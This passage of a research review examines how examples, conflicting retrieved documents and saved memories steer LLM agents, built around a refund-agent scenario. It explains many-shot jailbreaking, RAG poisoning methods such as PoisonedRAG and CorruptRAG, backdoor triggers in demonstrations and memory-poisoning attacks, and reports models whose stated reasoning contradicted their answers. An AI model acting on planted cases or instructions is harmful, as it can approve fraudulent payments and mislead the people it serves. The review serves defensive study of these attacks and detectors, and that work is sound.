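| *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* | Rule | A new harmful request | Susceptible safety-trained models | Last |
| Han and colleagues | Verdict | Yes or no, given two opposing pages? | Six open models, 4B to 14B | First |
| Naphade | Verdict | Yes or no, given one document on each side? | Four models, including Llama-3.1-70B | First, slightly |

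The explanation fits rules and verdicts fairly well, and the split has a plausible cause. Given a list of short examples, a model may continue the pattern, and the nearest part of a pattern is often the best guide to what comes next. Given two long documents, it may form a view from the first and read the second in that light. But this is a guess, and swaps of conflicting text had effects in both directions, which is evidence against any firm rule that models follow the first document.

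On look-up tasks, where every pattern in the table appears, the exact question matters more than the type of task. Finding the only relevant passage, recalling an original value and identifying the current one are different problems, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Chattaraj and Raj found a correlation of only 0.21 between scores for first and newest values. Larger models were better at recalling the first value, but size did not significantly predict success with the newest. Wang and Sun had found, in a different set of models, that larger models resisted old values better.

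The rows are also hard to compare because the experiments on rules used short examples and those on verdicts used whole paragraphs, often with different models. Length or wording could explain the difference as well as the task does. A better test would give one model the same set of refund cases and ask three questions: what happened in the first case, what rule do the clerks follow, and should this refund go through? If the favoured end changed when only the question changed, the explanation based on task would be much stronger.

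### A late approval in the refund log

The refund agent has to infer a rule from a few short cases, so the evidence above suggests the last case is the main concern. Suppose the single approval comes after the seven referrals, and the model gives each case half the weight of the one after it. The approval, with a weight of 1, then narrowly outweighs the referrals, which total 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/128, or 0.992. If the discount is only 10% per step, the referrals total 4.7 and easily outweigh the approval. Under this simple weighting, GPT-3's response to three positive reviews and one negative implies a discount of more than 45% per step, if it had no general preference for "Negative". Current models may well discount less.

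A model can reasonably give older examples somewhat less weight when the order reflects time, because rules change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of models that learn from experience in their input, treats such a change as a question of whether past examples still apply.

Suppose there is a 2% chance before each case that a new policy allowing direct approval takes effect, and clerks depart from the current policy 5% of the time. After seven referrals and one approval, the probability that the policy has changed is about 0.3, so a careful clerk should still refer the $640 request. A second approval in a row would raise the probability to about 0.9.

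That calculation assumes that the shop's own clerks wrote every case. An outsider who can plant two late approvals would produce the same 0.9, and the clerk's only mistake would be that assumption. Any bias towards the end of the input would also give the planted cases more weight. The attacker may not even need a new decision. An old approval repeated in a recent support ticket could act like the repeated preference in Guo and colleagues' dialogues, where the last mention of a preference was not the last update to it.

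A planted case can look exactly like the first case under a new policy, so the agent needs data showing when each decision took effect, when its record entered the log, and whether the record's author had authority to approve the refund. That data has to come from the system that stores the records, because anyone who can write a false case can also give it a false date.

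## When do examples override an explicit instruction?

Whether examples override an explicit instruction depends heavily on the model. In experiments by Camassa and Shiller, a single scripted reply that broke a simple instruction made four of 13 models ignore the instruction at least half the time. Another model still followed it 95% of the time after 50 such replies. Models usually follow the instruction more often when the replies vary, when the instruction agrees with their training, and when they reason before answering. Most of this evidence comes from examples that look like the model's own earlier replies, so it applies more directly to an agent's history than to documents the agent retrieves.

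### One instruction against fifty replies

Each of Camassa and Shiller's conversations begins with the user asking for the same kind of answer to every question. In the simplest version, the instruction is to always answer "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 questions with scripted assistant replies that all say "EU", ask a new question, and check which answer the model gives. They ran 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths.

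Five conditions used fixed phrases like these. Eight others required the model to perform a task. For example, the instruction might ask for translations into Russian while the scripted replies translate into French, or for JavaScript while the replies contain Python. On average, the 13 models followed the instruction 27% of the time with fixed phrases and 43% of the time with tasks. The table shows seven of the models. The "limit" is the smallest number of scripted replies at which a model followed the instruction no more than half the time.

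| Model | Fixed phrases: average | Fixed phrases: limit | Tasks: average | Tasks: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

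Half of the tested lengths had eight scripted replies or fewer, so very long conversations aren't the main reason for the low averages. General ability doesn't explain the ranking on fixed phrases, which didn't correlate significantly with scores on a hard science test or an instruction-following test. On tasks, the correlation with the instruction-following test was 0.55 and just missed significance. With only 13 models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

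Switching to the pattern is sometimes reasonable. The Bayesian formula described earlier also predicts a switch once enough examples outweigh the starting preference, and the user in these conversations never complains about the scripted replies. After 43 French translations, Hermes-4 70B reasoned that the user had probably wanted French all along and that the request for Russian was the mistake. A person might well think the same. Another of its answers is harder to defend, because the model noted in its written reasoning that the earlier replies were wrong and concluded that every answer should be "USA", but then answered "EU".

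### What helps the instruction win

Unlike the fixed phrases, the tasks require the model to engage with each question, and their replies vary. Camassa and Shiller separated these two differences with two extra conditions. In one, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities", while the scripted replies all said "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about an animal, while the scripted replies were about geography, or the reverse.

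GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 10% of the time when it had to answer "USA", 17% when it had to label questions, and 79% or 94% when it had to write sentences, depending on the topic. Gemma-3 27B showed a similar but smaller difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output is the main source of robustness, possibly because identical one-word replies give the attention heads that copy text an exact string to repeat. But Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, following the instruction 99% of the time with "USA", 93% with labels, and only 51% or 73% with sentences. The conclusion holds for two of the three models tested. If it also holds for retrieved cases, a log whose entries all end with the single word "Approved" would be riskier than one in which clerks describe their decisions in their own words.

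Some models followed an instruction much more often when it agreed with their trained values. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, and instructions to say the opposite 6% of the time. This comparison also swapped the scripted replies, so in the second case both the model's training and the examples conflicted with the instruction. The average gap across all 13 models was only 12 percentage points, and it mostly disappeared when models had to express a liking or dislike of helpfulness in full answers. In that test, the gap for Opus was one point, while Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking.

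Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning, and both did better with it. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on tasks. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on tasks. GPT-5.2's 17% is higher than its fixed-phrase figure in the table above, so the 64% should be compared only with the 17%.

Training can also make a model more likely to follow an instruction. Llama 3.3 70B followed fixed-phrase instructions 99% of the time, compared with 89% for the earlier Llama 3.1 70B. OLMo 3.1 32B was released in versions from several stages of its training. After one scripted reply, the earliest version followed the fixed-phrase instruction 43% of the time, compared with 85% for the next, which had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. But both fell to zero by 16 replies, and a final stage of reinforcement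 learning made no difference.

Camassa and Shiller warned six models that some of the assistant's replies would be scripted, and five of them then followed the instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B improved most, from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, which the researchers attribute to noise in a small sample, but noise seems unlikely to explain such a large drop over 15 trials at each of several lengths. The warning also named the wrong answer, which may have made the model more likely to give it, but no experiment tested this.

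Asking a model whether it will follow the instruction is a poor way to predict what it will do. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 93% of the time. Asking also changed how often models followed the instruction, raising GPT-5.2's rate from 10% to 33% and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41% to 14%.

### Whose voice the examples are in

All of the scripted replies sit in assistant messages, so the model probably treats them as its own past answers. A retrieved refund case normally arrives in a tool or user message, as a record of what somebody else did. A model might follow the pattern in what appear to be its own replies but ignore the same text in a document. Camassa and Shiller didn't compare the same examples in assistant messages and in retrieved documents, so their percentages may overstate the risk from retrieved cases.

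Some evidence suggests that contrary examples can work even when they aren't in the assistant's voice. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* tested Qwen2.5-14B on 870 pairs of words. Suppose the prompt tells the model to read "mouse" as "letter", then asks it to complete "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the…". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substituted word (here, "mouse") from zero to 59%. Adding one sentence that used the words the other way round, such as "The letter eats crumbs", reversed the model's preference. The same kind of sentence had almost no effect without the instruction. However, the paper tested only one fairly small model and put the instruction and the sentence in the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that a retrieved document would be as effective.

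*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of conversation and reading. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate with another model, but only 13.5% after reading long documents. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% after debate and 18.4% after reading. These results are consistent with models being more affected by conversations they take part in, but that may explain only a small part of the gap. The debates were about moral dilemmas and safety, while the reading was about politics, and a debate opponent is also trying to persuade.

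### An agent's own history

The limit on Camassa and Shiller's results matters less for agents, because an agent's transcript is in its own voice. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a simple case of the problem, in which Qwen3 wrote a tutorial on nested functions in Python. When the user then asked it to reflect on its response, it wrote another tutorial instead.

Failed tool calls provide a more controlled test. When an agent's call fails, the software around the model usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript so that the model will try something else. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this works on six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible calls, the models gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.06. After the transcript showed that this call had failed, that probability rose to 0.54.

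To find the cause, Gumaan split the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

log p(call | after failure) − log p(call | before) = copying + meaning

The copying term is the change in the probability of a repeat when the transcript contains the call followed by a neutral acknowledgement. The meaning term is the further change when an error message replaces that acknowledgement. Copying accounted for 83% of the total. The error message should have made a repeat less likely, but its effect was small and sometimes went the other way. Neither a system-prompt instruction not to repeat failed calls nor a more detailed error message detectably changed the probability of a repeat. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed most of the effect.

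Gumaan then had Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks, such as finding a contact or writing a file, in up to six steps each. The table compares six ways of handling failed calls. "Blocked" means the software prevented the model from writing the same text again.

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
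| Call and error kept | 10 of 24 | 31% | 29% |
| Call and error kept, with "do not repeat" instruction | 14 of 24 | 24% | 17% |
| Call replaced by a description | 8 of 24 | 16% | 8% |
| Call and error deleted | 8 of 24 | 80% | 67% |
| Call and error kept, repeats blocked | 10 of 24 | 8% | 12% |
| Call replaced by a description, repeats blocked | 8 of 24 | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure caused the most repetition because the model always chose the most likely next token, so it made the same mistake again when given the same input. Some randomness in the model's choices would reduce this repetition. The model solved the most tasks with the instruction, but the instruction's effect on exact repeats was small enough to be chance, so it may have helped in some other way. Blocking repeats prevented most of them, but the model didn't solve any more tasks. In one run with blocking, the model kept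 the same bad call and began adding pieces of the error message to it.

One model of half a billion parameters can't show how a current agent would behave, and Gumaan found that the pull towards repetition weakened with size within each model family. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related problem in larger models. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though they were scored only on the latest addition, not the inherited total. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so length was part of the problem. Past errors still affected larger models, but not models that reasoned before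 answering. This agrees with Camassa and Shiller's results, although reasoning removed the problem more fully for sums than for fixed phrases.

Coding agents also follow standing instructions less reliably as they work. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A file in each project contained an instruction to start every function with a particular comment. A second file that contradicted this instruction had no detectable effect. But with each further function the agent wrote, the odds that it included the comment fell by about 5.6%. At a constant rate, the odds at the sixteenth function would be about 42% of the odds at the first, but the actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions.

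The agent may have been imitating its own omissions, since every function without the comment is an example that contradicts the rule. But imitation alone doesn't explain why the decline started, because the functions with the comment are examples that support the rule. The instruction was also further back in the input with each new function. McMillan designed the study to test the layout of the files and noticed the trend while analysing the data. It appeared in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions.

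If a flawed history causes flawed behaviour, developers may try to correct the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over 319 unfinished planning tasks in which another agent had saved a wrong value. In one version, they added a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value. In another, they rewrote the history to show the agent saving the right value, but left the wrong one in place.

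The models got 66% of the remaining items right with the note, compared with 51% with a note of the same length that had no useful content. The rewritten history lowered the share they got right from 50% to 44%. If the models were simply copying, both changes should have helped, because both put the right value in the input. One plausible explanation is that these models use the history to work out what still needs doing, so a false record of success makes them skip the repair. The two versions also differ in where the value appears and who seems to have written it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness.

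A second test, in simulated everyday apps, supports this explanation. When a database write had not taken effect, the models completed 45% of tasks if the write was recorded as failed and 28% if it was recorded as successful. So if our refund agent has wrongly approved a payment, deleting the approval from its transcript is risky. This evidence favors a truthful note that the approval broke the $500 rule and still needs reversing.

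### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

Examples can also override instructions that are much more general than "answer in Russian". Many-shot jailbreaking, first described in 2024, made a model comply with a harmful request by first showing it hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with other harmful requests.

The broad misbehaviour that Afonin and colleagues produced with narrow examples is a less direct effect. Camassa and Shiller describe this as a model inferring a broadly misaligned persona from a few examples. The model can infer this because narrow examples fit more than one rule. If every example shows an assistant giving reckless advice about money, the rule could be "give reckless financial advice" or "be a reckless assistant". The examples don't rule out the broader rule, just as eight referrals of large refunds don't rule out "refer everything".

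Telling the model to put safety first reduced this misbehaviour, while telling it to put the context first increased it. A common kind of system prompt could therefore make the problem worse. For example, a developer who tells an agent to follow retrieved examples closely, to keep formatting consistent, may also lead it to follow the bad ones.

### Instructions about how far to trust documents

Developers often include a general rule about retrieved text in the system prompt. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a rule matters. Its "strict" policy made the documents the main source of truth, even when they appeared mistaken. Its "soft" policy told the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

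Researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, changed one statement in a document to support a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. In one case, Llama-3-8B answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. Given the altered document, it kept that answer under the soft policy but changed it to "Uncharted" under the strict policy.

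The strict policy led to more wrong answers in all 15 systems. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer about 20% of the time under the strict policy and 8% under the soft one. For four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the averages were 37% and 25%. Four models trained to search for information were the most easily misled, at 48% and 38%. Across three sets of questions, the average difference between the policies ranged from 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. It stayed at roughly 8 to 12 points in two models when Zhou and colleagues reworded the policies. The difference also appeared on medical exam questions in English and Chinese.

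Models that gave the planted answer under the strict policy were in one sense following instructions rather than making an error, because the prompt told them to rely on the documents even if they looked wrong. More surprisingly, the stronger models often didn't give that answer. Their prior knowledge may have outweighed the instruction, or the other, unaltered documents may have supported the right answer.

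Zhou and colleagues found little sign that the strict policy corrected enough of the model's own mistakes to be worth using. With unaltered documents, average accuracy on the trivia questions was nearly the same under both policies. In a closer check of 500 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, the strict policy increased harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 points but did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers that accurate documents corrected. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

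These documents contain claims, so applying the results to demonstrations is an inference. Neither policy fits the refund agent well. A soft policy depends on the model having learned the right answer in training, and no model learned this shop's refund limit that way. Under a strict policy, the agent would have to trust a planted case even if it looked wrong. The developer would do better to state the limit in the system prompt and add that past cases can't change it. The agent could then check each case against that rule, although Camassa and Shiller's results suggest that some models would still depart from it after enough contrary examples. Training models to rank instructions by their origin can make them follow such a rule more reliably.

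## How do attackers plant documents that win the conflict?

For an attack to work, the search must return the planted document when someone asks the attacker's chosen question, and the model must then give that document's answer instead of the one in the legitimate documents returned with it. In tests on standard document stores, attackers have achieved both most of the time. Their success rate falls steeply when the store holds many legitimate documents that answer the same question, though the drop is much smaller for some planted documents than for others.

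### Being found and being believed

Many later papers build on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025), which defines two conditions for a planted text. The text meets the retrieval condition if it is among the k texts in the store that score as most similar to the question. It meets the generation condition if the model gives the attacker's answer after reading that text alone.

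Meeting the generation condition is easier than winning a real conflict. A model may give the attacker's answer when the planted text is its only context, but not when the context also includes three honest documents. A stricter "preference condition" would require the model to give the attacker's answer with the honest documents also in its context.

Zou and colleagues planted texts with two parts, one that resembled the question and one that supported the false answer, and tested each part separately. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the search always returned texts with only the first part, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. With only the second part, the attack succeeded only 69% of the time because the search returned about half of those texts. With both parts, it succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles,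 the second part was enough by itself because the search nearly always returned it.

To meet the preference condition, an attacker can use the same tendencies that affect any other conflict. Several planted texts that agree look like a majority, and models may favour a text that claims authority or a recent date. A close match to the question may also help, because systems that rank documents by similarity put the best match first, and models slightly favoured the first of two opposing documents in several experiments. This benefit from position is an inference, because those experiments didn't involve an attacker.

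### Five planted texts for five places

Zou and colleagues tested an attack on three stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions for each. For every question, they planted five texts that supported a chosen wrong answer. The system retrieved five texts and passed them to Google's PaLM 2. In the main version of the attack, the attacker knew the question but couldn't see the store or query the search component or the model. The attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively.

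The attack did about as well in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, with success rates of 94–100%. A large store gives little protection because a planted text competes only with the few texts that resemble the question.

These rates are weak evidence about conflict, however. When five planted texts competed for five places on Natural Questions, they filled 96% of them, so the model rarely received a document that wasn't planted. In a separate test that varied how many of the five texts were planted, the attack succeeded on 48% of questions with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

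The one planted text beat the other four almost half the time, but those four often didn't answer the question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the top five texts for 50 of these questions without an attack. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the right answer. The planted text was therefore often competing with one or two texts that supported the right answer and some irrelevant material.

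The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer. It even counted a reply in which GPT-4 said the false answer was true in an alternate universe but not in ours. When people checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

### Adding honest evidence

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how attacks perform when the document store contains more texts with the right answers. They ran 13 attacks on five standard datasets, then on medium and large versions of each, expanded with such texts. The system retrieved five texts and used GPT-4o-mini as the model. They excluded questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer even without an attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the success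 rates.

The table gives their results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and one version of CorruptRAG, a newer attack from Zhang, Chen and colleagues. "Places" is the average share of planted texts among the five retrieved.

| Store | PoisonedRAG: places | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG: places | CorruptRAG: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| Medium expansion | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
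| Large expansion | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original store was already well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. The benchmark's researchers attribute this mainly to the different model. GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer 27% of the time even though nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. It may have relied on its prior knowledge, and some of the planted texts may also have mentioned the right answer, as Zou and colleagues had noticed in a few of theirs.

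The added documents displaced some planted texts and contradicted the rest. In the medium store, planted PoisonedRAG texts still filled more than two of the five places on average, but the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. In Zou and colleagues' test, it succeeded 76% of the time with two planted texts out of five. The two tests used different models, but the main reason for the lower success rate is probably that the other places in the medium-store test held correct answers instead of loosely related text.

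This is also why retrieving more documents doesn't reliably protect a system. On the original Natural Questions store, most attacks worked about equally well however many texts the system retrieved, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. On HotpotQA, Zou and colleagues' attack still succeeded 41% of the time when five of the 50 retrieved texts were planted.

### One document against several

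Planting five documents for every question takes a lot of work and is easy to notice, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG to work with one. Like a PoisonedRAG text, a CorruptRAG text supports the false answer, but it also mentions the right answer and presents it as out of date. This gives the model a reason to discount the accurate documents, however many there are.

With one planted text among five, CorruptRAG succeeded on 85–97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, compared with 52–69% for a single PoisonedRAG text. The search returned both almost every time, so the difference came from how the models responded to them. Rearranging one version of the CorruptRAG text lowered its success rate from 97% to 78% without changing how often the search returned it.

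When Zhang and colleagues also added correct evidence, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. Both versions did worse in the benchmark, even though it allowed five planted texts per question. The simpler version fell from 89% to 14% in the medium store and to zero in the large one, where the search no longer returned it. The other version, shown in the table, presents the same claim as ordinary background knowledge. In the medium store, it filled fewer places than PoisonedRAG but succeeded more than four times as often. This is good evidence that the content of a planted text can matter more than the number of copies.

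Tran and colleagues describe several more recent attacks that need no access to the search component and use natural-looking documents. One of these, AuthChain, combines a self-contained chain of evidence with signs of authority. Another recent attack, UniC-RAG, uses the same small set of texts against many questions. But it requires access to the search component, and it works well only if the attacker's sample of questions resembles the ones users later ask.

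Newer models seem harder to mislead, though the evidence is patchy. All ten models tested in the 2025 benchmark were substantially vulnerable, but a Claude model resisted much better than the rest. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.6 adopted planted answers less often than small open models did. Those experiments altered a document the model was already going to read, so an attacker who also had to get the search to retrieve the document would presumably succeed less often.

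### Claims, examples and instructions

The fraudster could get the refund approved by planting a claim, a forged case or an instruction, but a defence that detects one of these may miss the others.

In the benchmark, one attack that plants instructions succeeded on 94% of the questions from Natural Questions, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG. Planted instructions are the easiest attack to recognise, because reference documents rarely need to contain instructions for a model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model to look for attacks. It caught 95% of the planted instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, while wrongly flagging 20% of clean texts in the same test. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered the success rate of planted instructions from 78% to 63% and left CorruptRAG's almost unchanged.

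Another detector, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), treats influential words that recur across the retrieved documents as a sign of a planted claim. At a sensitive setting, it caught more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of six small open models. But legitimate documents also repeat the right answer, which can trigger false alarms. At a more balanced setting, the false-alarm rate was 13% on ordinary questions and 39% on 17 questions for which at least three legitimate documents gave the same answer. The method should also miss a lone planted document, since it needs the same words to recur in several.

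*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) removes each retrieved document in turn and measures how the model's answer and uncertainty change. This can catch a single influential document. The paper's claims cover only false factual content and explicitly exclude planted instructions, attempts to shift opinions, and attacks that activate only on a trigger word.

Even without any defence, their planted texts succeeded only 0–1.1% of the time when the system used ordinary keyword search. This doesn't show that keyword search is safe, because the texts were rewritten versions of correct documents. A text that closely matches the question's own words, as in PoisonedRAG, should rank well in a keyword search.

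None of these detection tests used planted demonstrations. A forged refund case would probably be hard to catch, because its only false claim may be that the refund happened. Methods that clean up suspicious text have done poorly against planted examples. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), translating the text into another language and back lowered average attack success by only 0.6%. Another method suppressed the attack more, but in one setting it also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by about 13%.

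### Attacks on the examples themselves

An attacker who can edit demonstrations can mislead a model without giving any of them a wrong label. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made small changes to the letters and words of examples and left the labels alone. They counted an attack as successful whenever a previously correct answer became wrong, which is easier than making the model give an answer the attacker chose.

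The attack succeeded against LLaMA-7B on a task of sorting texts by topic 59% of the time with one example and 98% with eight. Wang and colleagues conclude that more examples make in-context learning less robust. But the attacker could edit every example, so adding examples also gave the attacker more text to change. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether seven unedited examples would protect against one edited one.

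The attack also required the model's scores for each possible label, and it normally tailored the changes to one known input. A version designed for inputs the attacker hadn't seen reached 72% on the same task. That version is closer to a poisoned case log, where the attacker can't know exactly what the next customer will write.

A planted example can also avoid the conflict with honest ones by teaching an exception. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, analyse this as a contest between the honest rule and the attacker's rule. With n clean and m planted examples, their formula is:

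odds of honest rule ∝ prior odds × (planted factor)^m × (clean factor)^n

Each factor is the probability of an example's answer under the honest rule, divided by that answer's probability under the attacker's rule. The calculation is the Bayesian one from earlier, without the discount for diminishing returns. Higher odds for the honest rule lower the limit on the attack's success.

Suppose the trigger is a mention of gold membership. The seven referrals in the refund log don't mention it, so they fit both the rule "refer large refunds" and the rule "refer large refunds unless the customer has gold membership". Each referral's clean factor is therefore about 1, so seven or even seventy of them wouldn't help distinguish the two rules.

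For example, with made-up numbers, if the exception starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against, and each planted approval of a gold member is ten times as likely under the exception as under the honest rule, three approvals make the two rules equally likely. A fourth makes the exception ten times as likely as the honest rule.

An honest case in which a clerk referred a gold member's request would be evidence against the exception. Ren and colleagues use this idea in part of their defence, which adds clean examples that resemble the suspicious ones. Even a large majority of honest cases may not protect the refund agent if none of them covers the situation the attacker chose.

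Retrieving past work exposes agents to planted examples. The benchmark's researchers adapted document attacks, with minimal changes, to agents that retrieve earlier tasks with their solutions, and report high success. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker plants records of apparently successful work. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes a case in which a planted record wasn't among the main search results but reached the agent through a link from a harmless record.

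### How far the tests resemble real systems

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows the question, but attacks often work without its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, success on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Their attack was less successful against an agent that wrote its own searches, working on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from the three datasets. In the benchmark, attacks were also weaker in conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier messages, and against a system that searches only when it needs to.

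PoisonedRAG succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, whether or not the attacker knew how the search component worked.

It is harder to judge how much correct evidence an attacker's documents would compete with. The standard datasets contain few correct documents per question, which favours the attacker. The expanded datasets contain many, which the researchers added specifically for the questions under attack. A famous fact on the open web probably has many correct documents too, while a small company's refund policy or a new product may have only one. There may also be more than one attacker. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) simulates this with eight plausible wrong answers for each question.

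An attacker can realistically get content into a store that copies public pages. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. But their main results, like the benchmark's and CorruptRAG's, come from fixed collections searched by text similarity. Live search engines also consider factors such as a site's reputation and try to remove spam, so the success rates can't be assumed to hold there and could be much lower.

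People appear to publish web content to influence AI answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin claims and attract few human readers. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, they repeated the claims about a third of the time, and some cited the network's articles. NewsGuard inferred that the network was aimed at AI systems, but its audit couldn't show that these sites caused every false answer, since the same claims also circulate elsewhere. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found that chatbots repeated such claims much less often, and it attributed the repetition mainly to gaps in reliable coverage. That fits the benchmark's results, in which planted documents did best when few honest ones answered the question.

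## What happens when an agent's memory is poisoned?

A false record in an agent's memory can change what the agent does in later tasks, even if the attacker does nothing more. In most tests, agents saved planted content readily but acted on it less often, and the rates varied widely with the memory's design. Acting on a false record can also produce new records that agree with it. Researchers have measured how often agents retrieve such records, but not how much the new records add to the harm.

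### How a saved case becomes a demonstration

An agent that learns from past work repeats the same cycle for every task. The system retrieves records of similar tasks as demonstrations, the agent does the new task, and if the task appears to have succeeded, the system saves it. In the notation of *MemoryGraft*, an attack on this kind of memory, the saving step is:

M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

Here M is the memory, q is the request, and R is the record of how the agent reasoned and acted. A saved pair has the same form as a worked example in a prompt, but it also implies that the action worked, which can be weak evidence that it was right. If the refund agent wrongly approves a refund, the payment still goes through and the customer doesn't complain, so a system that looks only for errors would save the approval as a success.

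*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these records of experience from stored facts, such as a customer's address, and from stored procedures, which the agent loads and follows step by step. A forged refund case would be a record of experience, while a false refund limit would be a stored fact.

Suppose the fraudster sends the shop a support ticket that mentions an earlier $700 refund, which a clerk supposedly approved without a manager. The agent reads the ticket to answer an unrelated question. When the session ends, the memory software summarizes the conversation and saves the invented refund as a past case, perhaps without noting that it came from a customer's message. Weeks later, someone requests a $640 refund. The search returns the false case alongside real ones, and the agent reads them all as the shop's own history. If it follows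 the false case, it approves the refund and saves that approval too.

The attack can fail at any point. The software may not save the story, or may leave out the important part when condensing it. Real cases may rank above the false one, or the agent may retrieve the false one and still follow the real ones. But the fraudster doesn't have to do anything after the first message. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which one email plants a record that has no effect until the user raises a sensitive topic.

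### What agents save

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which content enters an agent's long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to save something.
- A standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful.
- The software condenses a conversation because it has grown too long or the session is ending.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

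The model selects what the agent saves unless an explicit instruction specifies it, so an attacker can get content into memory without asking the agent to remember it.

They also list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't separate trusted from untrusted material when condensing it. The other five are in the surrounding software. It mixes all sources in one input, doesn't check new memories or new procedures before saving them, and lets outside content influence when condensing happens. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use, which can entrench a bad step.

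Dash and colleagues built MPBench, which has 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack. In each case, they planted content in material the agent read, such as a file or web page, and checked whether the agent saved it. They then made a related request in a new session to see whether the agent acted on it. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "acted on" is a share of the cases in which the agent had saved the content.

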